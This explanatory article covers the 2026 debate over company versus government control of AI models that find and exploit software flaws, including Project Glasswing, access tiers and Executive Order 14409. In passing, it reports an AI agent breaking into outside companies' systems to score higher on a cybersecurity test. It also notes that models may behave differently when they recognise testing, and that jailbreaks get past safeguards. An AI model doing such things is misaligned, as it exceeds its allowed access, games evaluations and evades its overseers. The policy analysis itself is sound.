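# Government or private control of AI models that can find and exploit software flaws

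## What these models are and what it means to control them

A cyber-capable model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model that can find serious flaws in software and exploit them with little human help. Claude Mythos Preview, which the US company Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, was the first to draw wide attention. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has since built its own. These are frontier models, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of their time, so they can also do ordinary work such as drafting contracts. Private companies own them. Governments want them for defence and espionage, and fear that criminals and rival states will use them. Since June 2026 the US government has also influenced who receives them and when. Companies, agencies, legislators and allied states now disagree about who should control such models, and much of the disagreement depends on a few technical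 facts.

### Flaws, exploits and patches

Most programming mistakes are harmless, but a few let an outsider crash a program, read data it should keep private, or take over the machine it runs on. Security specialists call these flaws vulnerabilities.

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a flaw that the model found in FFmpeg, a library that many services use to decode video. The decoder divides each frame into slices and keeps a table of which slice each part of the picture belongs to. Parts that belong to no slice are marked with the number 65,535. Ordinary video has only a handful of slices per frame, so no real slice gets that number. But an attacker can build a frame with 65,536 slices. The decoder then confuses a real slice with the marker for "no slice", writes data outside its proper memory and crashes. The underlying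 mistake dates from 2003, and a rewrite in 2010 made it dangerous. Every human reviewer and automated test since then had missed it.

Before the model found it, this flaw was a zero-day, meaning it was unknown to those who could fix it. An exploit is a working method of using a flaw to break into or disrupt a system, and Carlini and colleagues thought this flaw would be hard to turn into one because it lets an attacker write only a few stray bytes. The model went further with the Linux kernel, the core software of most of the world's servers, where it chained several flaws together so that an ordinary user could take complete control of the machine, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Exploiting flaws has traditionally been the scarce skill. Just Security's *Too Dangerous to Deploy* puts the share of discovered flaws that anyone has ever exploited at 5 to 6 percent, and treats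 the model's ability to write exploits unaided as a bigger change than its ability to find flaws.

A patch is a change to the program that removes the flaw. The software's maker writes it, and then each user has to install it, which often takes weeks or months. During that gap, the patch helps attackers by showing them where the flaw was (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, 2026). They can then attack any machine that has not installed it. Specialists call a flaw at this stage an N-day. The order in which people learn of a flaw therefore matters, even when everyone involved wants it fixed.

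The work of finding a software flaw is the same until almost the last step, whether the goal is to repair the flaw or to attack through it. Carlini and colleagues put Mythos Preview in a sealed computing environment with a program and its source code, and gave it a paragraph essentially asking it to find a security flaw. The model read the code, guessed where it might fail, ran the program to test the guess, and produced a report with a demonstration exploit and the steps to reproduce it. Maintainers want the exploit because it proves that the flaw is real and lets them test a patch, but attackers want it too.

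Anthropic did not set out to train a model to hack. Carlini and colleagues say the ability came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy, which made the model better at both patching flaws and exploiting them. If that is right, nobody can build a model that is good at patching but not at exploiting, and any company that trains a model to program well enough will also make it capable of hacking.

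### Weights, hosted access and safeguards

A trained model consists of its weights, a very large set of numbers. Anyone with a copy and enough computer chips can run it. Some developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, as the Chinese company DeepSeek did in January 2025. Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed* points out that nobody can undo such a release. Developers can't recall a stolen copy either.

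Most companies at the frontier keep their weights and sell hosted access instead. The model runs on servers that the company owns or rents, and customers send it requests over the internet. Because customers never hold the model, the company can record what they ask, turn a customer away or switch the model off. In June 2026, a US export-control directive barred foreign nationals from Anthropic's two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company suspended access for everyone because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Hosting doesn't keep out every unauthorised user, and some had already reached Mythos Preview through one of Anthropic's vendors. But a host can shut out an intruder it has discovered, which it can't do to someone who has copied the weights.

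Safeguards are the filters and training that make a model refuse or limit dangerous requests. They let a company sell the same underlying capability with different levels of restriction. *When Models Are so Capable They Can't Be Released* (Forrest, 2026) describes an example from June. The public got Fable 5, which passed requests deemed too dangerous to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Mythos 5 went to trusted partners, the organisations that receive a restricted model before the public or instead of it. Since October, Anthropic has offered security professionals three tiers of access, with fewer blocks for those who qualify.

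Safeguards are the weakest of these controls because a request to repair code and a request to attack it can look identical. Anthropic reported in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that many users found the filters too broad. It also said it suspected that no developer can yet make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks, the tricks that get round safeguards. According to the company, the jailbreak that had alarmed officials consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. The government's letter gave no details to compare with this account. In any case, safeguards restrict only people who reach the model through its host. Someone with the weights can run the model without the filters and can retrain it to refuse less.

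### Five kinds of control

"Control" of a model can mean at least five things. Ownership is title to the model and the right to profit from it. Custody is possession of the weights. Control of release is the power to decide who gets the model and when. Control of use is the power to decide what people may do with it. Oversight is the power to inspect all of this and to punish breaches.

One party can have all five, but different parties can easily hold different ones. Suppose a company owns a model and sells an intelligence agency a copy, which the agency runs on its own machines. A ministry picks the hospitals and banks that may use the company's hosted version. A hospital left off the list sues, and a court reviews the ministry's choice. The company has ownership and shares custody with the agency, the ministry controls release, and the court has part of the oversight. Control of use is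 harder to assign. The sales contract may forbid the agency to spy on its own country's citizens, but the company cannot see what happens on the agency's machines, so its ability to enforce the contract depends largely on whether an outsider can check.

In 2026, the Trump administration also sought control over the use and release of AI models that it did not own. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use an earlier Claude model for mass surveillance of civilians or for autonomous weapons without human oversight, and the administration responded by labelling the company a supply chain risk, according to American Action Forum's *The Mythos Breakthrough*. That dispute was about use, and ownership was never in question. In late June, the administration gained control over release when OpenAI offered its new GPT-5.6 Sol only to customers the administration had approved, although OpenAI still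 owned and ran the model. OpenAI objected to this arrangement as a "long-term default" (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*).

Control is also divided within the government. Parts of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US agency for electronic spying and code-breaking, lost access to Mythos 5 after the White House imposed limits (DiMolfetta, 2026). Oversight has lagged. The White House finished a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August but had still not published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, so outsiders can hardly judge whether officials are following it.

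### What was new in April 2026

States had long built the best hacking tools in secret. The NSA's headquarters at Fort Meade, Maryland, houses much of the world's most advanced cyber technology, and some of its best tools have long been highly classified, as VandeHei (2026) notes in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*. Outsiders therefore cannot say whether Mythos Preview was better than what intelligence agencies already had. But clearly a private firm now held such a capability and was open about it. Anthropic announced the model on a website, named the companies that would receive it and posted a price of $25 per million tokens (fragments of words) going into the model and $125 per million coming out. The model also took much less expertise to use. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked it for an exploit in the evening and had a working one by morning.

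Anthropic also decided alone to keep the model from the public and give it to selected organisations for defensive work, in a programme it named Project Glasswing. Just Security argued that no regulator had the authority to demand this restraint and that no government could have stopped the company from choosing otherwise. The Commerce Department's use of export controls in June casts doubt on the second half of that claim, but it was fairly accurate in April. Nobody had used such powers this way before, and officials learned of the capability when and how the company chose to tell them.

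Governments therefore had to ask for access, which was awkward for Washington because in March the Defense Department had applied its supply chain label to Anthropic and President Trump had told federal agencies to stop using the company's technology. Some agencies worked around the ban to test the model, including the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which evaluates AI models for the government. European governments, most of which had no access, asked why a private American firm was making decisions that so directly affected their security. By late August the NSA's deputy director wanted access to "all" models, as DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*.

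### April to December 2026

- 7 April: Anthropic announces Claude Mythos Preview and gives it only to selected organisations.
- 2 June: President Trump signs Executive Order 14409, the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which creates a voluntary scheme for early government access to models above a classified threshold of cyber capability ("covered frontier models").
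- 12 June: The Commerce Department bars foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic withdraws both from all customers.
- 26 June: OpenAI limits GPT-5.6 Sol to customers the administration has approved, and Mythos 5 returns to a small group of defenders, O'Brien reports.
- 1 July: Anthropic restores both models after the government lifts the export controls.
- 17 July: CNBC reports, in *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), that the White House is choosing recipients; an official denies that it approves releases.
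- August: The White House completes its testing framework and does not publish it.
- 4 October: Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, reports a new body under the Director of National Intelligence, who oversees the spy agencies.
- 5 November: OpenAI announces GPT-6 Cyber, a model for finding and patching flaws, as Johnson (2026) reports in *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails*.
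- 6 December: VandeHei reports that the administration asked AI companies to pause work that could help break encryption.

The December report contains claims that officials have not confirmed. VandeHei writes that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the NSA and CAISI of unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption, though none had broken it. He also writes that the administration has rejected or pulled back several unreleased models. He does not name his sources, and he could not establish whether every company paused. Two days later, the NSA replied in a statement to Lotz (2026, *NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats*) that it "is not slowing down advances in technology, contrary to reports". This denial is narrow, because an agency could ask for a pause on one line of research, or hold back one model, and still say that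 it was not slowing technology as a whole.

Congress has begun to consider putting such powers into law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three proposals that would each set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. One of them, the MONITOR Act, would require approval before any release of an advanced model. Hashim, Irwin and Ford see this as formalising what the administration already does.

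### Five answers

People who have thought about who should control cyber-capable models give five main answers, and some hold a mixture.

- Leave control with the companies, which build the models, know them best and can get them to defenders quickly.
- Let companies own and run the models, but have a government agency test each one before release and help decide who gets it first.
- Put the models in public ownership and custody, because a capability on a par with a state's most closely held weapons should not belong to a private firm.
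- Have legislatures write the rules and courts enforce them, so that neither a company nor a president can decide alone.
- Give access to as many people as possible, since every restriction leaves someone's systems undefended and concentrates power in those who hold the models.

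## The case for leaving control with the companies

People who want companies to keep control of cyber-capable models would change little about how Anthropic handled Mythos Preview in April 2026. The developer would own the model, hold the weights, choose who gets access and when, and limit what users do with it through contracts and safeguards. The company's board would do most of the oversight, and regulators and courts would step in if the company broke a law that applies to businesses in general. The companies also want the government's help with some things, so the dispute is mostly about who makes the final decisions.

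### Why a company might do it better

Adam Thierer makes the general case in *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published by the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank. He wrote it in June, after reports that Trump administration officials had discussed taking shares in AI companies. Thierer describes markets as a "discovery process" in which many firms try different things and customers abandon the failures, because nobody knows in advance which techniques and products will work. Officials who own part of the industry have to decide beforehand which firms deserve support and which techniques to develop. Thierer expects markets to stagnate as a result, and he thinks the history of state control over communications technology shows that it also endangers speech and freedom. He would address the risks of AI through broad-based taxes or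 regulations that apply generally.

Thierer's argument is about AI as a whole, and only part of it applies to models that can hack. Customers can find out which model writes the best patches. But when a criminal misuses a model, most of the victims are not the developer's customers, so they can't punish it by switching to a competitor. Thierer also argues mainly against state ownership, so much of his criticism wouldn't apply to a government that only tested models before release.

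The companies put more weight on speed. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (2026) predicts that hacking ability will almost certainly spread worldwide, so defenders have limited time to use the current lead. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compares the slowness of political institutions to that of Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a full day to say hello to another tree.

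A company that hosts its model is also the first to see misuse. OpenAI says it can respond by blocking more requests, cutting a customer's quota, asking for proof of identity again, moving the customer to a lower tier or removing access. A regulator could order the same steps, but it would usually have to learn of the abuse from the company first. The June export-control directive is good evidence that this knowledge matters, because officials ordered a restriction that Anthropic could not reliably apply, and defenders lost access along with everyone else.

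Private ownership may also protect people from the state, as Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon suggests. The Pentagon thought the company's bans on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons were too vague and wanted to use the models for "all lawful purposes", according to Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist*. Anthropic refused and lost its military contracts, but it could explain itself in public and go to court. In August a federal judge ruled that the Pentagon's decision to label the company a supply chain risk was unlawful retaliation, according to *Anthropic IPO Preview*. An engineer in a state laboratory who had the same objection could resign, but the state would still have the model.

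How much a refusal achieves depends on how badly the government needs the company. At the height of the dispute, a Defense official told Axios that talks were continuing only because "these guys are that good". A company with a mediocre model would have had no such leverage. Once several companies have equally good models, a hospital or a spy agency that one of them turns away can go to another. A company may also give in, as OpenAI did when it objected to the administration approving customers for GPT-5.6 Sol but complied anyway.

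### Project Glasswing

When Anthropic announced Glasswing on 7 April, many members had already been using Mythos Preview for several weeks. The eleven outside launch partners were mostly technology and security companies, such as Apple, Microsoft and CrowdStrike, but also included the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that supports open-source software. Anthropic also admitted more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Members could search their own code and open-source code for flaws. Anthropic covered up to $100 million of their usage, after which they would pay the list price. It gave another $4 million to open-source groups, mostly through the Linux Foundation. In return, members were to share what they learned with one another as far as they could. Anthropic promised a public report within 90 days.

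Anthropic soon wanted to add about 70 organisations. The administration reportedly opposed the plan, citing security risks, according to Just Security. On 2 June, after several weeks of work with its partners and the US government, Anthropic announced about 150 new members in more than 15 countries. According to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the company chose organisations for which a successful attack on their code could be catastrophic. It estimated that a major attack on most of the new members could affect more than 100 million people. They included organisations in power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware, and each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before it got the model.

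The announcement did not name the new members or their countries. Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* reports that an unnamed source told the Financial Times the countries included France, Germany, India, Japan and South Korea. Outsiders could read the selection test but couldn't check whether Anthropic had applied it evenly.

In October, Anthropic moved Glasswing's members into an enlarged scheme that takes applications. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes three tiers:

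| Tier | Work it allows | Who can apply | User limit | Target time for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | None by default | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Authorised tests of critical systems such as power grids and interbank transfers | Organisations | 25 | None |

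Applicants prove their identity and describe their work, and those seeking the upper tiers must also run background checks on staff. Anthropic normally records what members ask the model so it can look for misuse. It forbids extortion, election interference and the mass destruction of data in every tier. Anthropic and the US government review each application for the top tier together, so officials have some part in release even under this company-run scheme.

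### Trusted Access for Cyber and Daybreak

OpenAI started earlier and let in more people. It announced its pilot on 5 February in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026). Users who verified their identity could do security work with fewer interruptions from safeguards, and teams that needed a more permissive model could ask to join an invitation-only programme. On 14 April, a week after the Mythos announcement, the company said it was opening the scheme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Those in the highest tiers would get GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version trained to refuse less, which can examine a program for flaws without its source code.

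Daybreak followed on 11 May, according to IDM's *OpenAI Daybreak Joins AI Cybersecurity Arms Race*. It now has two levels: Daybreak Blue offers OpenAI's mainstream models for common defensive work, and Daybreak Red gives approved organisations specialised models for riskier jobs such as break-in tests. Since August, security and consulting firms such as Accenture, IBM and Cloudflare have been able to use the models on behalf of their clients. The clients get the findings and help with repairs, but not access to the model, according to OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026). This arrangement suits, for example, a small water utility that has no staff to run a hacking model.

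By September, Daybreak had 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces. OpenAI then promised $1 billion in subsidised access, training and support, and wanted defenders to use it within six months. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) gives priority to water systems, electric grids, local governments, community banks, nonprofits and open-source maintainers. In the spring, Just Security had worried about much the same organisations, pointing out that schools, hospitals and utilities were missing from both companies' schemes.

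The two companies disagreed openly about how many people should have access. In its April plan, OpenAI criticised limiting such systems to "a very small number of approved partners", without naming Anthropic. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) denies that it is "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". Six months later, an independent researcher could apply to Anthropic for access and expect an answer in two days. Rivals are supposed to check one another in roughly this way, but Anthropic had said from the start that it meant to widen access, so it might have done so without competition.

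At first, competition did less for anyone outside the group of large firms. OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) named 17 organisations that had joined its programme, including five of Glasswing's eleven launch partners: Cisco, CrowdStrike, JPMorgan Chase, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks.

### Who decides inside Anthropic

Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public on 26 October, and the filing shows who its managers answer to. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees may not directly hold the company's stock, elects a majority of the board. A single special share carries 50.1 percent of the vote on almost everything else, according to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The seven co-founders, including Amodei, hold that share through a company called Founder LLC. Public shareholders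 will get one vote per share and cannot outvote the founders, according to *Anthropic IPO Live* (Wise, 2026). The founders lose this power only if fewer than three of them remain in Founder LLC for 90 days.

The trust has the right to choose directors, but the founders and employees together can overrule it, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the filing. Mowshowitz also thinks the trust looks like a good governance body, "not an AI safety body".

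This structure helps anyone who wants the company to hold back dangerous models, because shareholders who want faster sales can't vote to force a release. Each founder has also pledged to give away 80 percent of their stake, and can do so without losing the vote. But the same structure leaves everybody else without a say. A hospital that Anthropic turns away can apply again after seven days, but the application goes to the same company. Anthropic may also withdraw a member's access "at any time in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaks its policies. A public agency that cut someone off would normally have to give reasons and allow an appeal.

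Elly Rostoum of the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), a think tank, writes that Anthropic is "behaving like a regulator". In her view, someone had to make the decisions because governments adopted the technology before they had any means of overseeing it, and she doesn't accuse the AI companies of grabbing power. Just Security likewise called Glasswing a promising start that "leaves too much to individual companies' judgment".

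Anthropic partly conceded this in April, when it suggested that an independent body with public and private members might be ideal for such work in the medium term. Under the October scheme, it still makes most of the decisions itself. OpenAI tries to rely less on judgment by using clear criteria and identity checks that it plans to automate over time. Such checks can verify an applicant's identity, but they are less help in deciding which of two honest applicants to serve first. OpenAI uses its own judgment for that, and its April plan put the financial sector first.

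### Money and the choice of partners

Banks are prime targets for hackers, as OpenAI says, and they are also excellent customers. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) argues that selective access lets the companies make money from dangerous abilities while keeping them from criminals. By June, organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access. Defenders who receive free credits may also become paying customers when the credits run out.

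Amazon, Google and Microsoft were all launch partners, and all three also offer Mythos Preview to Glasswing members through their cloud services. Amazon is also an investor in Anthropic. A neutral official listing the companies whose software most people depend on would probably have put all three near the top, so these ties don't show that Anthropic chose them for commercial reasons. But choosing them served both the public interest and Anthropic's own, and an outsider can't tell from the list which mattered more.

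### Pausing alone

A company's willingness to give up money is better evidence of its motives. On 30 November, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. As an experiment, it will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research to make AI more powerful. The wait affects research the company regards as vital. On Mowshowitz's reading of the October filing, Anthropic's core plan is to have AI improve AI, and it expects to lose to its rivals if that plan fails.

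Anthropic had also delayed pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve the security of the weights and the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it does what its developers intend. In a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. OpenAI had paused training earlier in the year, but only after an AI agent broke into outside companies' systems to score higher on a cybersecurity test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

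The pauses show that a private owner can hold back without an order, though they don't restrain anyone else. Lifland (2026) welcomes Anthropic's steps but thinks they fall well short, in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. He and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the six-week delay would put off dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

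In June, Anthropic had made much the same point about pauses. It argued that if one laboratory stopped, the main effect would be to change who leads the field (Quartz, 2026). A real slowdown would need several leading laboratories in several countries to stop on the same terms, each able to verify that the others had stopped. Training runs are easy to hide, and a company that secretly continued could take the lead.

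More than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta have asked the US government to help build a mechanism that could slow frontier AI development if necessary. Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed the letter, and Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it, Fortune (2026) reports. The companies with the most to gain from being left alone are asking for outside help with the pace of development, though they still want to choose their own customers.

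## The case for government supervision of releases

Supporters of government supervision want a public agency to test each cyber-capable model before release and help decide who gets it first. The developer would still own the model, hold its weights and run it for customers, though the testers would need temporary access. The company and the government would share control of release, while the company would set most of the rules on use through its contracts and safeguards, and agencies would do most of the oversight. Supporters disagree about whether the agency should be able to block a release or only advise against it.

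### Why a company's judgment may not be enough

A developer that releases a dangerous model too early bears only part of the resulting harm. If criminals use the model to shut down a chain of hospitals, patients miss operations, the hospitals pay to rebuild their systems, and taxpayers may cover some of the bill. The developer may face lawsuits, but it can't lose more than it is worth, and it keeps the profits from an early launch if nothing goes wrong. An agency that answers to the public has more reason to consider the harm to the hospitals.

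Agencies also know much more than developers about which real systems foreign spy services are probing, though developers can measure how well their models break into test systems. An agency that knows a hostile state has been studying one manufacturer's water pumps can test a new model on similar pump software and get the manufacturer early access to it. In *After Mythos*, a May memo for the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Rosen and Covino proposed that the Office of the Director of National Intelligence combine classified intelligence with what CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, learns from companies and outside testers. They think restricted launches such as Project Glasswing give defenders an advantage only if agencies also share information quickly enough for flaws to get patched.

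Finally, national defence shouldn't depend on a company's goodwill. Anthropic chose to hold back Mythos Preview in April, but by May OpenAI's GPT-5.5 reportedly had similar hacking abilities, so the public depended on the restraint of two companies. Rosen and Covino estimate that model performance doubles every four months. If so, more companies will soon face the same choice, and one careless release could undo the caution of the rest. They also point out that companies usually use their most advanced models internally before, or instead of, releasing them. Testing of those models is voluntary and uneven, so officials may not know what the strongest ones can do.

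Trump administration officials have described the problem in military terms. In a July announcement from the White House (2026), Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said the administration was "bringing a wartime footing to the cyber domain", and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent promised to use frontier AI "to stay ahead of our adversaries". These statements give more reason for urgency than for having officials help choose a company's customers.

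Anthropic accepts much of the argument. It supports mandatory tests, independent evaluation and a government power to block high-risk models, according to *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, a report by 高 (2026) for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Google would prefer an independent body that the industry supports and the federal government oversees.

Rosen and Covino ask for less than Anthropic does. They want CAISI to negotiate testing agreements with developers, but they don't propose a power to block releases. Voluntary testing helps most when a company means well but has missed something. It does little to address the worry that a company may lack goodwill, because such a company can refuse to sign an agreement.

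### Executive Order 14409

By early May, the White House was considering an order that would give the government a formal role in vetting all new AI models, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026), which cited the New York Times. Some officials wanted the government to see new models first but have no power to block them. The White House then scheduled a signing ceremony but withdrew the order after technology executives had arrived, according to *New AI Executive Order* (Cooper, Cease and colleagues, 2026).

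The May draft of President Trump's AI security order reportedly gave the government 90 days to review a model. The White House withdrew the draft over concerns that it would make American companies less competitive with China, according to *Trump signs AI security order requiring voluntary 30-day government review* (2026), an unsigned Your AI Reference article that cites the Council on Foreign Relations. Trump signed a version with a 30-day review period on 2 June.

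In its section on frontier models, the text in the Federal Register first gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks, 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring a model's "advanced cyber capabilities". The agencies also had to set the threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". Only hacking ability counts towards this threshold, so danger in another area, such as biology, would not qualify a model.

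The NSA's director decides which models are above the threshold, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science and technology adviser, the head of CISA and others. A developer can ask whether a model it is still building is likely to qualify. The order provides no appeal and, under a closing clause, creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government in court.

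A developer can then let the government examine a covered model for up to 30 days before any "other trusted partners" receive it. Under the order, those partners get the model before the public does, so the public could wait considerably longer than 30 days. News reports often leave out the partners and say the government gets access 30 days before release. While it has access, the government must meet requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk and intellectual property.

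Developers also "collaborate with the Federal Government to select trusted partners". The partners should help promote secure innovation and protect critical infrastructure, but the order sets no other criteria and doesn't specify who decides when the company and the government disagree. A separate clause directs CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate. The companies' first access schemes didn't include many such organisations.

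Another clause creates a clearinghouse for software flaws. The Treasury leads it in consultation with the NSA, CISA and the National Cyber Director. Companies and operators of critical infrastructure can join voluntarily. The clearinghouse is meant to keep them from searching the same code twice, confirm that reported flaws are real, decide which to fix first and help distribute the patches.

The order also states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing them. A company can therefore stay out of the scheme without violating the order. But the disclaimer covers only that section, and the order leaves agencies' powers under other laws intact. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export controls against Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

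The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says the scheme could miss a dangerous model if a major developer declines to take part, the criteria are too narrow, or the review is too short to find the risks. Funding is also a problem, because the order relies on existing budgets and the Treasury had not specifically requested funds for the clearinghouse for the 2027 fiscal year.

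### Who does the testing

Before the order, CAISI was the government's main tester of frontier models. It belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a civilian agency in the Commerce Department. According to the Congressional Research Service, earlier agreements gave NIST access to major new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before and after release, but did not provide for publishing the results. In May, companies signed new agreements for reviews before release. Officials were not blocking any models then, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government*.

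CAISI has most of the federal government's technical expertise on frontier models, according to Rosen and Covino, but no statute sets out its powers. They want Congress to pass one and give CAISI at least $84 million a year. They also want CAISI to test models that companies use only internally, which the existing agreements appear to leave out.

CAISI's position soon weakened. The June order doesn't name it, gives NIST only a consulting role and has the NSA decide which models are covered. Administration officials also told CAISI that month to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies carried out the order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which cited the Wall Street Journal.

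A good reason to involve the NSA is that it can compare a model with its own classified hacking tools and with what it knows of other countries' tools. But it also breaks into foreign computers, so it has its own uses for the models it tests. And the public learns less when a spy agency leads the work. In late August, the NSA's deputy director would not say which companies were taking part in the new programme, DiMolfetta reported.

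Neither agency can get a definitive answer from a test. Rosen and Covino warn that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, so they may behave differently in a test than in use. Evaluators also often underestimate how much more a model can do with software that lets it use tools and work through a long task. A model that passes a 30-day review may prove more dangerous than it seemed once thousands of people have used it. Rosen and Covino would therefore fund research on better tests and have the government accredit independent testers.

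### The launch of GPT-5.6

In late June, before the framework was ready, two White House offices, one responsible for cybersecurity and the other for science and technology, asked OpenAI to give GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners at first. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. An unnamed source told Axios that officials had intervened because the model had "Mythos-like" capability. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved the model.

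OpenAI thought the model was ready for the public. According to OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, the strongest version, Sol, was competitive with Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, a test of hacking ability, while producing about a third as much text. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, Sol found flaws and some of the building blocks of an attack but did not put together a complete attack by itself. OpenAI concluded that Sol was below the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its safety policy. According to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had planned an open launch until the government made its request.

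About 20 companies got GPT-5.6 on 26 June. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that the government had approved them. OpenAI's announcement says only that it had "shared" their participation with the government, which could mean that officials merely saw a list. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had given a "green light" for a broad launch. OpenAI released the model widely the next day, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026).

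The restricted phase lasted 13 days, less than half of what the order allows for the government's review alone and about as long as Altman had told his staff to expect. Supporters of supervision can fairly say that such a short delay was worth accepting for more testing of a model that good at hacking. But most defenders had to wait too, as OpenAI complained, and outsiders can't tell whether the extra testing found a problem that OpenAI had missed. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* points out that the process had no published criteria or defined timelines in the eight weeks after the order.

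### Gold Eagle and the list of partners

The White House announced the clearinghouse on 14 July under the name Gold Eagle, according to Mayer Brown (2026), a law firm. The White House said it was already taking in reports of flaws, ranking them and coordinating checks. The clearinghouse could be very useful if several powerful models search the same open-source code and the volunteers who maintain it get many reports of the same flaw. But a government database of unpatched flaws is also an attractive target for hackers, as the Congressional Research Service had warned a few days before the announcement.

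On 17 July, CNBC reported that Gold Eagle would also decide who received new models. According to Quartz's (2026) summary of the report, companies would need the government's agreement before they brought partners into a launch. Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, took this to mean that the partner lists for Anthropic's Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak now needed approval too. A White House official denied that the administration approves releases and said that "decisions on timing and scope of releases rest entirely with the companies".

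The official account of Gold Eagle supports the denial, since it describes work on software flaws and doesn't mention choosing who gets a model. But officials had just asked OpenAI to delay a broad launch, and Lutnick had restored Mythos 5 to roughly 100 approved organisations after the shutdown. These actions are hard to reconcile with the denial. Still, the government does not seem to have gained as much control as CNBC's sources expected, as Anthropic still decides most applications to its October access scheme.

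### The August framework

The order also required a voluntary framework for how reviews would work. According to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft, and the White House said on 3 August that it had finished the framework on time. More than ten companies went over it with officials the next day. The White House did not publish the framework, so most of what outsiders know about it comes from people who attended or heard about the meetings.

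According to those sources, quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework applies to closed models, whose weights the developer keeps to itself. A covered model must have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, but the framework doesn't clearly define either condition. During the review, the model would stay in a high-security environment with limits on which employees could use it and detailed logs of who did. Various officials would take part, and Axios reports that National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, Bessent and Lutnick jointly lead the process.

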